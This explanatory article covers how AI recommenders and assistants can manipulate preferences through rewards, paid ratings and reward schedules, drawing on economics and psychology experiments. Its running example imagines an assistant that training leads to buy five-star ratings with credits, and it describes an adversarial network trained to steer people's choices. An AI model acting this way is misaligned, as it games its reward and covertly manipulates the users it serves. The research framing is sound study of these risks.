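# Preference manipulation by AI systems: how rewards and tailored offers change what people say they want

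## Preferences, statements and offers: the basic distinctions

AI systems manipulate preferences when they use rewards, tailored offers or recommendations to change what people choose, say they want, or actually want. These are mostly recommender systems, which pick the posts, songs or products a person sees, and chat assistants built on language models. Sometimes a company intends the influence, for instance because a sponsor pays for it. It can also result from ordinary training, when a system scores higher if the people it serves become easier to please or predict. The subject draws on economics, psychology, philosophy and computer science, which use some of the same words, especially "preference" and "incentive", to mean different things.

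A small example shows how preferences, statements and offers differ. A woman asks an assistant to help her pick a news subscription. The Courier and the Ledger cost the same, but the Ledger is worth 12 dollars a month to her and the Courier 9. The assistant offers her a one-time credit of 5 dollars if she takes the Courier and rates it highly, and she does both.

### What she wants, says and picks

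Her underlying preference is how she ranks the two services when no reward depends on her choice or her answer, and it favours the Ledger. Her stated preference is what she says she wants in a survey, a chat or, as here, a rating, where she gave the Courier five stars. Her revealed preference is what her choice suggests she wants, given the options and prices she faced. She took the Courier because 9 + 5 is more than 12. An observer who doesn't know about the credit will conclude that she prefers the Courier. An observer who does know can conclude only that the Ledger is worth at most 5 dollars more to her than the Courier.

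Even that inference assumes that she weighed her options sensibly. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that nobody can recover both a person's preferences and her degree of rationality from behaviour alone without some normative assumptions, a result cited in *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022). She may mildly prefer the Ledger and have weighed that preference against the credit, or she may strongly prefer it and have clicked on whatever carried a coloured badge. Asking her is also unreliable, since people misreport what they want and the wording of a question can sway them. Builders of recommender systems have mostly settled for using behaviour. Franklin and colleagues reported that platforms had widely dropped users' ratings because the ratings predicted behaviour less well. Predicting behaviour is a poor test here, because a credit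 makes her next click easy to predict but reveals little about her taste.

The news reader may also have meta-preferences, which are preferences about her own preferences, including which ways of changing them she would accept. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, give the examples of a film that someone enjoys while wishing not to, and of one author's unwanted dislike of mushrooms. A credit that gets the news reader started on the Courier's long foreign reports helps her if she wishes she had more patience for them, but works against her if she thinks of the Courier as a bad habit. She may also care how her tastes change, and be content to acquire one by reading but not for money. Ashton and Franklin argue that only knowledge of meta-preferences can separate welcome shifts from unwelcome ones,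 because the chain of causes may look the same in both. They concede that their proposal has a gap, because a system could change the meta-preferences too. They expect these to be more stable than ordinary tastes, but leave open how hard they are to change.

### Four things the credit can change

The most obvious change is to her options. The Courier now costs 5 dollars less, and she can respond to the price without her tastes having to change. Economists have this effect in mind when they define an incentive as an intervention that alters the costs or benefits of an activity. *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, 2012), a survey of fifty experiments, uses this definition.

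Because the credit also pays her for a rating, it can change what she reports without changing anything else. She gives the Courier five stars when she would otherwise have given it three, which is a small case of what economists call preference falsification.

An offer can also change the news reader's beliefs, because it carries information about whoever makes it. In *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, Bénabou and Tirole (2003) model a "principal" who knows something about a task that the "agent" does not, and who sets a reward in light of that knowledge. The agent infers from the reward what the principal knows, so the reward affects the agent through this inference as well as through the payoff. The news reader might reason that a company with data on thousands of subscribers would not push a bad paper, or she might equally reason that a good paper would not need to pay her. In the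 model, the discouraging inference requires that the offerer knows more than she does and is more inclined to pay when the thing on offer is unattractive. If a company gives credits mainly for services that people keep once they have tried them, the second condition fails and the credit is a sign that the service is good.

Finally, the preference itself may change. After a month with the Courier, she likes it better than the Ledger, at equal prices and with the same facts. This is a preference shift in the strict sense. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes distinguish it from a state-dependent preference, in which money changes how a decision feels only while the money is there (she thinks like a bargain hunter until the bargain ends). They give the example of their own diet when they lived in Italy, where they ate far more pasta than they had in their home countries. If they went back to arepas or potatoes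 on returning to Bogotá or Santa Fe, their taste for pasta was state-dependent, but if they kept eating pasta, their preferences had changed.

The equivalent for the news reader is to withdraw the credit and ask her again. This is a good test, but it removes only the price effect and the paid rating. A belief she formed because of the credit will remain after it is gone, and so will a cancellation form that she cannot face filling in. Similarly, Bowles and Polanía-Reyes count an experimental effect that outlasts the incentive as consistent with changed preferences, but add that other explanations are generally possible. Telling the four apart takes more than one observation.

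| What the credit changed | What happens when it ends | What would single it out |
|---|---|---|
| Her options | She goes back to the Ledger | Even while the credit runs, she says in an unpaid, private answer that she would take the Ledger at equal prices |
| Her report | Her rating falls | She gives fewer stars in an anonymous rating that earns nothing, while she still has the subscription |
| Her beliefs | She may stay with the Courier | Her ranking reverts when she learns that a coin toss decided which service carried the credit, or sees both services' records for accuracy |
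| Her preference | She stays with the Courier | Her new ranking survives equal prices, easy switching, unpaid questions and full information |

No row distinguishes a change in her preferences from a change in her beliefs about herself. She may have come to like the Courier, or she may have found out by reading it that she would always have liked it. Her behaviour would look the same in either case.

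Franklin and colleagues offer a framework for how the fourth kind of change happens. Its four parts are preference, behaviour, capability (a person's physical and mental skills) and choice architecture (their term for the surroundings in which the person acts). Choice architecture affects the other three. Capability affects preference, since people tend to like what comes easily to them. Behaviour and preference affect each other, and so do behaviour and capability. The credit changes the choice architecture, which gets her to read the Courier. As she reads it, she learns to find her way around it quickly. She comes to like it because it is easy to use, and so she reads it more. On this account, a payment for one choice can change her tastes even though nobody set out to change them.

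The framework is a preliminary sketch and does not estimate the strength of the effects its arrows represent. Franklin and colleagues define a preference as any mental process, conscious or automatic, that brings about a sense of liking or disliking, and they include beliefs about consequences. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that "preference" often covers beliefs too and call the vagueness tolerable for now. It is harder to tolerate with paid offers, because better information can correct a mistaken belief about the Courier but will not change a taste.

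The confusion gets worse when the system keeps learning from the same people it influences. An earlier paper by the same pair, *The Problem of Behaviour and Preference Manipulation in AI Systems* (2022), describes this difficulty. Suppose the assistant's recommendations of the Courier earn better ratings each month. The system may have got better at finding people who already liked the Courier, the users' preferences may have changed, or the system may have taught users that five stars bring 5 dollars. The rise in ratings alone doesn't show which of these happened.

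### Two meanings of "incentive"

Developers train many such systems partly by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which actions that lead to a higher reward become more likely. The reward is a number, and the rule that computes it is the reward function. Developers often intend this function to represent what people want. They may write it by hand or estimate it from human feedback. In the second case, people judge a set of outputs, a model learns to predict their judgements, and the system trains to get high scores from that model. Suppose the assistant earns a point whenever a user gives a recommended service four stars or more. Early in training, it produces varied messages, some offering credits and some not. Messages with credits earn more points, so training makes them more common, even if nobody instructs the assistant to buy ratings.

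This story involves two rewards, the woman's 5 dollars and the system's point, and the literature uses "incentive" for both. For an economist, the incentive is the 5 dollars, a benefit offered to a person on condition that she does something. "Inducement" is a clearer name for it. In AI research, the incentive usually comes from the system's objective. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) informally says that a system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour raises the reward, or lowers the loss, that the system receives in training. An incentive to change the person the system serves can be called an influence incentive.

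*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) makes the idea precise using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs with separate kinds of node for the system's decision, facts about the world and the score, joined by arrows from cause to effect. In the paper's example, a recommender chooses posts to maximise clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and both the posts and the opinions affect the clicks. The designers want the system to get clicks by matching posts to the user well, not by polarising her. The system has an instrumental control incentive over her opinions if it can affect its score by changing them. This is the case if she would click on the same post at a different rate had some other post first changed her mind. In the subscription example, the path runs from the offer, through the user's rating, to the point.

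Either kind of incentive can occur alone. A shopkeeper who prints a coupon offers an inducement without any training objective. A recommender rewarded for clicks has an influence incentive even though it pays no one. Carroll and colleagues list reasons why a system may fail to act on an influence incentive, including limited data and too little training, and they note that the incentive itself depends on what power the system has over people. An assistant with no means of issuing credits will not learn to issue them. An assistant rewarded for a year of subscriptions instead of a single click has more ways to gain from changing a reader slowly.

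### Whether the credit is manipulation

Grant (2006), in *Ethics and Incentives*, lists incentives, coercion and persuasion as ways of getting other people to do what one wants. An inducement offers a benefit on condition that someone says, chooses or does something. Persuasion supplies information, arguments or framings that a person takes into her own reasoning, as when the assistant compares the two papers' foreign coverage. Coercion threatens or imposes a penalty that leaves her only one acceptable option, for example if refusing the Courier meant losing her saved articles. Deception deliberately causes a false belief, for instance that the Ledger is about to close. The wording for persuasion and the emphasis on threatened penalties follow *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which is about AI agents influencing one another, though its definitions also apply to people.

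Manipulation is harder to define. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, define it as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason, and treat deception as a special case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term for influence without the person's full awareness or understanding, and notes that researchers disagree about where legitimate influence ends. Ashton and Franklin hold that people can be manipulated while knowing about it and how it works, a question philosophers have long debated. Carroll and colleagues describe the possible definitions along four axes (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) without trying to settle on one, and how the credit counts depends on the axis.

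An assistant has an incentive to offer users something in exchange for high ratings if its reward function gives it points for those ratings, but not if it earns the same reward whatever they say. Carroll and colleagues treat incentives as informative about manipulation but not required for it, because a system with random settings could in principle behave manipulatively by accident.

Intent is meant to exclude such accidents. In their usage, a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this implies nothing about the system's moral status and does not excuse its designers. One test they review, which Ashton adapted from criminal law, requires that the system had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. The assistant meets three of these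 conditions: it could have described both papers evenly, it receives the rating, and the rating earns it a point. Foresight is harder to establish because doing so requires access to whatever model of the world the system has. A more practical check, based on an idea from Kenton and colleagues, is whether the system would adapt if its actions had different effects. If credits stopped raising ratings and further training then made the assistant stop offering them, that would be some evidence that the offers served to raise its score.

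Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences. She can see the 5 dollars, but she may not know that her stars are used to train the assistant, that the Courier's owner funds the credit, or that her neighbour got no such offer. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably a prerequisite for manipulation. On their account, a person who knows of the influence is being persuaded if she meaningfully assents and coerced if she does not. A weakness of this scheme is that if she fully understands the deal and takes it, the deal counts as persuasion, even though nobody has given her a reason to think well of the Courier.

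Carroll and colleagues cite a definition by Richens and others on which an action harms a person overall if they would have been better off, on balance, without it. In the first month the offer puts her ahead, with 14 dollars of value instead of 12. If she then forgets to switch back, she loses 3 dollars a month, and by the end of the second month the offer has left her worse off. Readers who trusted her five-star rating may lose too, but a test of her outcomes alone will miss their losses. Akbulut and colleagues would count a separate harm in the process whenever an attempt to influence her bypasses her reasoning, even if the attempt fails. Their nine studies, with 10,101 participants, suggest that process and outcome harms need to be measured separately, because how often a model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether it changed people's beliefs or behaviour.

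The comparison gets harder if her taste has shifted. If the Courier is now worth 13 dollars a month to her and the Ledger is still worth 12, the credit left her better off by her new ranking but 3 dollars a month worse off by her old one. Comparing her with her former self treats every change as damage, though people change anyway, often for the better. It is more sensible to compare her with the person she would have become without the assistant, but someone has to decide whether "without" means no assistant at all, one that recommends at random, or a competitor's.

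## What payment does to what people say and want

A payment such as the news reader's 5-dollar credit can change what people say and want, as well as lower a price. People may say whatever earns the money, come to believe what they said, lose interest in something they used to do for free, or look mainly for reasons to accept. Psychologists and economists have studied each of these processes, but in their experiments people, usually researchers, set the payments. How much of this research applies to an AI that pays people depends on the process.

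### Saying what pays

Timur Kuran, an economist and political scientist, coined the term "preference falsification" in 1987 and built a theory on it in his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*. His cases are mostly political and include citizens of communist Eastern Europe who publicly supported governments they disliked. In his account, people decide what to say in public by weighing the rewards and penalties that others attach to each statement against the inner discomfort of misrepresenting themselves. That discomfort grows as their statements move further from what they think. People differ in how much they mind, and so in how large a reward it takes to change what they say.

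Kuran's rewards are mainly approval and reputation, but money fits the same calculation. Suppose the news reader dislikes each false star as much as losing 2 dollars. If she privately thinks the Courier deserves three stars, giving it five feels like losing 4 dollars but earns her 5, so she gives five. If she thinks it deserves two, giving it five feels like losing 6 dollars, so she answers honestly. With many readers like her, the company's lukewarm ratings would become five stars, but its bad ratings would remain. A 10-dollar credit would buy five stars even from readers who think the paper deserves one.

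Researchers uncover this kind of misreporting by asking the question again where nobody can reward or punish the answer, as in a secret ballot or an anonymous survey. A list experiment does this by hiding each answer in a count. A random half of the Courier's subscribers see four harmless statements, such as "I read the news before breakfast", and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus "I would recommend the Courier to a friend". If the average counts are 2.1 and 2.5, the difference of 0.4 means about 40 percent would recommend it, though no individual has revealed their view. If 80 percent recommended it when the company paid them to, roughly half of those recommendations were insincere. The method needs large samples because the harmless statements add noise, and it cannot show who misreported.

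A feedback form that pays 5 dollars for a five-star rating will attract five-star ratings even if it is anonymous, so the payment also has to stop depending on the answer. Users of an assistant may have another reason to be guarded in their answers, because the company asking for the rating often runs their accounts.

People who misreport their preferences can also change what others sincerely believe. Kuran argued that people who conceal a preference usually have to defend the one they claim with facts and arguments, which distort what everyone else knows. Over a generation, people may come to support an arrangement sincerely because they have never heard anyone criticise it. Paid reviews could have a similar effect on a smaller scale, because the next subscriber reads them without knowing that the reviewer received a credit.

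### Coming round to what one said

If the news reader still gives five stars in an unpaid, private survey, she may have persuaded herself that the rating is deserved. *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959) reports the classic experiment on this. Male students at Stanford spent an hour loading spools onto a tray and giving pegs quarter turns, tasks the experimenters had chosen to be dull. The experimenter then told some of them that his usual helper was away, and offered them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant, who was actually a student playing a part, that the tasks were fun. Afterwards, an interviewer who did not know which group anyone was in asked each student to rate the tasks from −5 (extremely dull) to +5 (extremely enjoyable).

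Festinger and Carlsmith analyzed the results of 60 of the 71 students, 20 in each group. Those who had told nobody anything gave an average rating of −0.45. The 20-dollar group averaged −0.05, which was not statistically different from −0.45. The 1-dollar group averaged +1.35, significantly higher than both other groups.

Festinger explained the pattern by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding thoughts that clash, in this case "the tasks were dull" and "I said they were fun". In his theory, the discomfort depends on the ratio D/(D + C), where D is the total of the thoughts that clash with the statement and C is the total of those that fit it. Twenty dollars is a good reason for having lied, so it raises C and lowers the ratio. One dollar is a poor reason, so more discomfort remains, and the student can reduce it by deciding that the tasks weren't so bad. Opinions should therefore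 change most when the payment is just large enough to get people to make the statement. If this is right, a company that wanted to change people's opinions as well as their ratings would pay just enough to get the ratings.

The psychologist Daryl Bem offered a rival explanation, self-perception, which involves no discomfort. He proposed that people work out their own attitudes partly as an onlooker would, from their behavior and its circumstances. An onlooker who hears a student praise a task for 20 dollars attributes the praise to the money, but if the student was paid only 1 dollar, the onlooker concludes that the student must have liked the task. Both theories predict the 1959 ratings. Festinger and Carlsmith had also recorded the conversations, and independent raters found the 20-dollar students, if anything, slightly more persuasive. This counts against a simpler explanation, that the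 1-dollar students argued harder and so convinced themselves.

The students the researchers dropped are a bigger worry. Seven of the eleven came from the 1-dollar group, including some who refused the job, told the woman the truth or suspected a trick. Those who hated the tasks most may have been the least willing to lie for a dollar. If so, leaving them out would raise the group's average, since a few strong opinions can shift the average of only 20 students.

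Later researchers mostly varied how much choice participants had instead of how much they were paid, reasoning that being ordered to say something false excuses it much as a large payment does. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested this version with 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. Two groups wrote arguments for a policy that students generally opposed, usually a rise in tuition fees. The experimenters reminded one group that they were free to refuse and just told the other to begin. A third group wrote about unrelated policies.

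| Group | Felt freedom to refuse (1 to 9) | Support for the policy afterwards (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Argued for the policy, free to refuse | 6.50 | 2.60 |
| Argued for the policy, told to begin | 4.44 | 2.66 |
| Wrote about other policies | 6.91 | 2.14 |

The students who were free to refuse felt freer, as intended, but their opinions moved no further (the difference was −0.03 standard deviations). Arguing for the policy did raise support, by about a quarter of a standard deviation compared with writing about something else. The study did not vary payment, so it does not directly contradict the 1959 experiment, but it undermines the idea behind that experiment, that a good excuse stops opinion from moving. It also had more than sixty times as many participants.

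The replication's results fit neither theory well. Students who argued against their own view reported more discomfort and conflict, which Bem's account does not predict. But among those free to refuse, the most uncomfortable were the least favourable to the policy, and Vaidis and colleagues found no sign that discomfort caused the change in attitudes. Thinking up arguments may have been enough to persuade the students.

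If people can be persuaded by reasons they come up with themselves, what an assistant asks for may matter more than how much it pays. A reader who earns a credit by writing three paragraphs in praise of the Courier has to come up with reasons to like it, which could shift her opinion slightly. Clicking on five stars doesn't require any reasons. It is still unclear whether a small credit changes minds more than a large one, since the main evidence that it does is one experiment with 20 people per group.

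### Paying for what people already did

Payment can also weaken an existing motive. Economists call this crowding out, and psychologists who study rewards for enjoyable activities call it the overjustification effect. Lepper, Greene and Nisbett showed it in 1973 with nursery-school children who already liked drawing with magic markers. Some children agreed to draw for a "Good Player" award, others received the same award as a surprise, and a third group neither expected nor received one. Two weeks later, the teachers put the markers out again without offering an award. The children who had drawn for a promised award showed half as much interest as before the study, according to *Intrinsic Motivation, Extrinsic Motivation and the Process of Learning*. They spent about 9 percent of their free time drawing, compared with 17 or 18 percent in the other two groups.

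Since the surprise award did no harm, the harm seems to have come more from agreeing to draw for a prize than from receiving one. Lepper and his colleagues reasoned that a child who draws to win something infers that she is drawing for the prize. This is close to Bem's reasoning about the dollar, but in reverse. A person who gets a small reward for an activity may conclude that she likes it, while someone who is rewarded well may conclude that she doesn't. A credit for reading the Courier could therefore reduce interest among readers who already enjoyed it.

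Psychologists have argued for decades about how general the effect is. A 1994 meta-analysis concluded that rewards do little harm overall. A 1999 meta-analysis of 128 experiments found that tangible rewards reduced people's later interest in a task if they had expected the rewards. Part of the dispute was about dull tasks, in which people have little interest to lose. The 1999 analysis also found that tangible rewards reduced interest more in children than in college students, and that praise tended to raise it. An assistant that praises users may therefore affect their interest differently from one that pays them.

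The best-known field study involves a charge instead of a reward. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks in 1998. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres began to charge parents 10 shekels, then worth less than 3 dollars, for collecting a child more than ten minutes late. They dropped the fine without explanation at the start of week 17. Late pick-ups at these centres averaged 8 a week per centre before the fine, about 16 during it and about 19 in the four weeks afterwards. In the four centres without a fine, the average fell from 10 in the first four weeks to about 8 in the last four.

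Gneezy and Rustichini give two main explanations for the parents' behaviour and say that their data cannot decide between them. The first is that the fine changed what parents expected to happen if they were late. The contract did not specify a penalty, so parents may have feared that the centre would eventually exclude their child. A small fine suggested that nothing worse would happen, and cancelling it did not bring the fear back. The second is that the fine changed what lateness meant. Parents had treated the teacher's extra time as a kindness that they should not abuse, but now they treated it as a service that they could buy. The effect might be easier to undo if the first explanation is right, because a centre could change parents' expectations by announcing a severe penalty, whereas a lost sense of obligation might be harder to restore.

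The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein questioned the original day-care data. In remarks that Econlib quoted in 2005, he complained that nobody had checked the accuracy of the research assistants' records and that he was not allowed to speak to the teachers. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) then reported a follow-up with ten centres, records for each family, and managers who had agreed to take Rubinstein's calls. Lateness again rose after the fine began, and rose further after it ended. The increase was greatest among families that had often been late before the fine. However, online respondents given the day-care scenario in 2020 said they would be more punctual under the fine and as punctual as before once it ended. Answers about an imaginary fine are weaker evidence than actual pick-up times, but the disagreement is a reason not to treat the effect as a general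 law.

The size of the payment also matters. In another experiment that Gneezy and Rustichini describe, every participant received 60 shekels for answering 50 questions from an intelligence test. Some were also promised 0.10, 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer. Those promised 0.10 did worst, below even the group promised nothing extra. Mentioning a price may change how people see a task in a way that reduces their effort, and a tiny reward may add too little motivation to make up for it. The same could happen with assistants and apps that hand out points worth a fraction of a cent, although their users may never have thought of rating a product as a favour in the first place.

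### Looking for reasons to accept

The payments discussed so far came with a fixed amount of information, but when people can investigate an offer before accepting it, a larger payment may also affect what they look for. This worry is behind many legal limits on payments for egg donation, surrogacy and medical trials. Ethicists call it "undue inducement" and argue that a high enough payment distorts people's judgement of the risks and leads them to accept what they would otherwise refuse. In *An experimental test of whether financial incentives constitute undue inducement in decision-making*, Ambuehl (2024) separates this argument into two claims and tests both. The first, about behaviour, is that payment biases how people handle information. The second, about harm, is that some transactions are therefore acceptable at low payments but not at high ones.

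In his first experiment, 671 American students considered eating whole insects, including mealworms and mole crickets, for either 3 or 30 dollars. They knew that their payment had been picked at random from these two amounts, so it gave no hint about how unpleasant the insects were. Most of them could first choose between a video giving reasons for eating insects and one giving reasons against. At 3 dollars, 81.2 percent chose the video in favor, and at 30 dollars 88.7 percent did.

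It is less certain that the videos changed what people did. The higher payment raised acceptance by 33 percentage points among students who could choose a video (from 38 to 71 percent) and by 23 points among students who saw none (from 36 to 59). The difference between these two increases is in the expected direction but not statistically significant.

To find out whether people were worse off, Ambuehl had them look at, touch and smell the insects after they had decided, then asked the lowest payment they would accept to eat them. A student who had accepted 30 dollars but now wanted at least 45 had made a 15-dollar mistake. About a fifth of choices were mistakes at the 3-dollar payment, but just under a tenth were at 30 dollars, because the extra money made up for a good deal of disgust.

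A regulator may still care more about the people who lose than about those who gain. Ambuehl therefore gives losses a weight α and gains a weight 1 − α. If g is the average gain at a given payment and L is the average size of the loss, the transaction does more good than harm when (1 − α)g is greater than αL, or when α is below g/(g + L). This limit was 0.183 for 3 dollars and 0.915 for 30 dollars. A cap that allows the transaction at 3 dollars but forbids it at 30 would make sense only if α were both below 0.183 and above 0.915, which is impossible. Anyone who weighs losses and gains equally (α = 0.5) would forbid the transaction at 3 dollars and allow it at 30.

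The 30-dollar offer may itself have influenced the prices that students named afterwards. Ambuehl therefore repeated the calculation with prices from students who had been offered 3 dollars and had seen no video. With these prices, the higher payment increased losses as well as gains, but there was still no weight at which a cap made sense.

His second experiment shows why biased inquiry need not be a mistake. Fifty-eight students in Germany could accept between 20 and 80 euros for taking a 50 percent risk of losing 100 euros. Before deciding, they chose one of two computerised advisors to consult. The Bold Advisor recommended every safe gamble and half of the losing ones. The Cautious Advisor rejected every losing gamble and half of the safe ones. Raising the payment from 30 euros or less to 70 or more increased the share choosing the Bold Advisor from 29.7 to 47.4 percent.

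In the version where participants keep the payment, m, even if they lose the gamble, wrongly refusing costs them m and wrongly accepting costs them 100 − m. When the payment is 20 euros, wrongly refusing costs 20 euros and wrongly accepting costs 80, so avoiding a wrong acceptance matters more. At 80 euros the costs are reversed, and avoiding a wrong refusal matters more. A person who cares only about average winnings and follows the advice should therefore switch to the Bold Advisor once m passes 50, so seeking encouragement when the payment is high can be sensible.

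The larger payment did, however, make the students too optimistic. After hearing the advice, they put the chance of avoiding the loss at 48.9 percent on average when the payment was low and 56.6 percent when it was high, while the true average was 50 percent in both cases. The share of mistaken decisions rose only slightly, from just under 20 percent, but the gains from accepting rose much more. Ambuehl again found no justification for capping payments, however heavily losses were weighted. The same was true in a follow-up with 348 participants where, in some rounds, the payment came at once and the loss three months later.

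The experiments support the claim about behaviour but go against the claim about harm, at least for students facing moderate and well-defined risks. Ambuehl calls for similar tests with real egg donors and surrogates, and notes that his measure of welfare leaves out autonomy and consent. Averages can also hide differences in who accepts. *Who Opts In?* (Ambuehl, Ockenfels and Stewart, 2022) found that payments disproportionately attract people who have difficulty learning about the transaction. These people decide with less information and are more likely to be disappointed.

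Ambuehl's participants knew which video was for and which was against, and their advisors had fixed error rates. That would often not be true when an AI makes the offer. A reader offered a credit for the Courier may ask the same assistant whether the Courier is any good. If she asks for reasons to accept, and the assistant's training rewards acceptance, nothing in the exchange directs her to the reasons to refuse. Ambuehl's finding that larger payments did not make people worse off is little evidence about that case.

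The table sets out what the evidence supports for each process.

| Process | What changes | Does it outlast the payment? | Effect of a larger payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting | The report | Not in the person's own private answers, though other people may go on believing the false ones | Strengthens it, by covering the cost of a bigger lie |
| Self-justification | The reported opinion, and possibly the belief or preference behind it | For at least a few minutes, when the experimenters asked | Weakened it in 1959, but the 2024 replication did not vary payment and casts doubt on the reasoning |
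| Crowding out | Liking for the activity (drawing), or either beliefs or a sense of obligation (day care) | Yes, two weeks later for drawing and three to four weeks later for day care | Unclear: a tiny payment can do worse than none, and a larger one can make up for the lost motive while it lasts |
| Biased inquiry | Beliefs, through the information people choose | Not tested directly | Strengthens the bias, but did not make people worse off on average in Ambuehl's experiments |

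## Reward schedules designed to steer repeated choices

Most of the experiments described so far varied how much people earned or what they had to do to earn it. An algorithm can also get people to favour one of two options only by controlling when rewards appear, even when both options carry the same number of equally valuable rewards.

### Fifty rewards in a hundred choices

Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, invited other researchers to compete at steering people's choices in a very simple task. A participant chooses between two options on a screen 100 times. Before each choice, a reward schedule (the rule for when and for which choices rewards appear) assigns a reward to one option, both or neither. The participant finds out whether the option she chose held a reward, but not whether the other one did. The designer of the schedule names one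 option as the target and tries to get her to choose it as often as possible.

The competition required exactly 25 rewarded trials on each side, so that designers could not put every reward on the target. With one-cent rewards, someone who clicks at random earns 25 cents on average, and someone who always clicks the same side earns exactly 25 cents. There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ ways to place the rewards under this rule.

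Dan and Loewenstein contrast two ways of searching for an effective reward schedule. Choice architecture relies on qualitative principles from psychology. For example, an architect who believes in first impressions might put all the target option's rewards at the start and all the other option's at the end. Choice engineering, their own term, searches for the schedule that works best on a quantitative model of how people choose.

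A popular model is Q-learning, which Suthaharan, Corlett and Ang (2021), in *Computational modeling of behavioral tasks*, explain for psychologists. The chooser keeps a value, Q, for each option, and both values start at zero. After each choice she updates the value of the option she chose:

Q(new) = Q(old) + α × (r − Q(old))

In this task r is 1 if she found a reward and 0 if she didn't. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, controls how far one result moves her. The value of the option she did not choose stays where it was. A second formula, the softmax rule, turns the two values into a probability:

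P(left) = e^(βQ(left)) / (e^(βQ(left)) + e^(βQ(right)))

If β is zero, she chooses at random. The larger it is, the more reliably she picks the side with the higher value.

Suppose that left is the target, α is 0.5 and β is 3. The table follows a chooser through five trials.

| Trial | Where the reward is | Her choice | What she finds | Q(left) | Q(right) | Chance of left next time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
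| 1 | Left | Left | Reward | 0.50 | 0 | 82% |
| 2 | Right | Left | Nothing | 0.25 | 0 | 68% |
| 3 | Left | Left | Reward | 0.63 | 0 | 87% |
| 4 | Neither | Right | Nothing | 0.63 | 0 | 87% |
| 5 | Right | Left | Nothing | 0.31 | 0 | 72% |

Each side held two rewards. She found both on the left and neither on the right, which she tried once. The rewards on trials 2 and 5 used up the right side's quota, but she chose left on those trials and so learned nothing about the right from them. If the trial 5 reward had been on trial 4 instead, she would have found it, and with the same choices her chance of picking left after trial 5 would be 36 percent instead of 72.

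A designer who wants a participant to keep choosing left should place the rewards for both sides on trials when the participant is likely to choose left. The participant will then collect the left rewards and miss the right ones. The difficulty is predicting which trials those are and saving enough rewards to keep the participant choosing left.

### Why the model of the chooser matters

Dan and Loewenstein tested several schedules on simulated Q-learners. When the schedule put the target side's rewards first and the other side's last, the learners chose the target side 55 percent of the time. With a schedule optimised for Q-learners, they chose it 64 percent of the time.

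The formula may explain why the intuitive schedule had so little effect. Once the target's 25 rewards run out, each further choice of the target lowers its value. At the learning rate in the table, five such choices in a row reduce that value to 1/32 of what it was. The chooser then has little reason to prefer either side for much of the session, and in the last 25 trials all the rewards are on the non-target side.

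Both schedules are static, meaning the designer fixes them in advance and every participant gets the same one. A dynamic schedule places each reward based on the person's choices and their outcomes so far. Dan and Loewenstein trained a neural network to do this, and it got the simulated Q-learners to choose the target 70 percent of the time.

These gains disappeared when the schedules were designed for the wrong model of the learner. Dan and Loewenstein also optimised schedules for a different model of choice, called CATIE, and tried them on the Q-learners. The static schedule reached 53 percent and the dynamic one 52 percent, both below the simple intuitive schedule. It is far from certain that people are Q-learners. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, question the usual assumption that a few gradually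 updated values both summarise a person's past rewards and drive their next choice.

### A network trained to steer people

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) modelled human choice with a small recurrent neural network rather than a formula they wrote themselves. They first trained the network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next, on the choices of 484 people who had done the task under ordinary schedules. It learned to predict each person's next choice from their earlier choices and rewards.

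The researchers then froze this network and trained a second one, the adversary, to control it. Before every trial, the adversary received the first network's internal state, its prediction for the next choice, the trial number and the number of rewards already used on each side. It then placed a reward on the left, the right, both or neither. The adversary trained by reinforcement learning and scored a point each time the first network chose the target, so the researchers built in an influence incentive on purpose. The program enforced the quota of 25 rewards per side by withholding further rewards from a side that had reached it, and by rewarding a side on every remaining trial if it would otherwise fall short. Training took hundreds of thousands of rounds, far too many to run with real people.

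Finally, they tested the adversary on 157 new people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. The first network now followed each person's choices instead of making its own, and passed its updated state to the adversary, which placed the next reward. Participants chose the target 70 percent of the time on average, compared with the 50 percent one might expect from equal rewards.

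The adversary had done better against its simulated people, at 76.4 percent. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the participants in the test may have differed from those who supplied the training data. More generally, they say, the adversary may produce sequences of rewards unlike any that the first network was trained on, and that network's predictions are likely to be poor in such cases. They kept the network small, at ten units in this task, partly to limit these errors.

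The researchers worked out the adversary's tactics by watching it play against simulated people. It usually began by rewarding the target option every time. Once the chooser had settled on the target, the adversary assigned rewards to the other option, where the chooser didn't see them, and rewarded the target only occasionally. This kept the chooser on the target and saved rewards for later. If the chooser strayed, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often until the chooser returned.

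Some simulated people tended to alternate between the two sides. After trying the non-target side and finding no reward, they usually returned to the target on the next trial. The adversary exploited this by placing a reward on the non-target side for that trial, just after they had left it.

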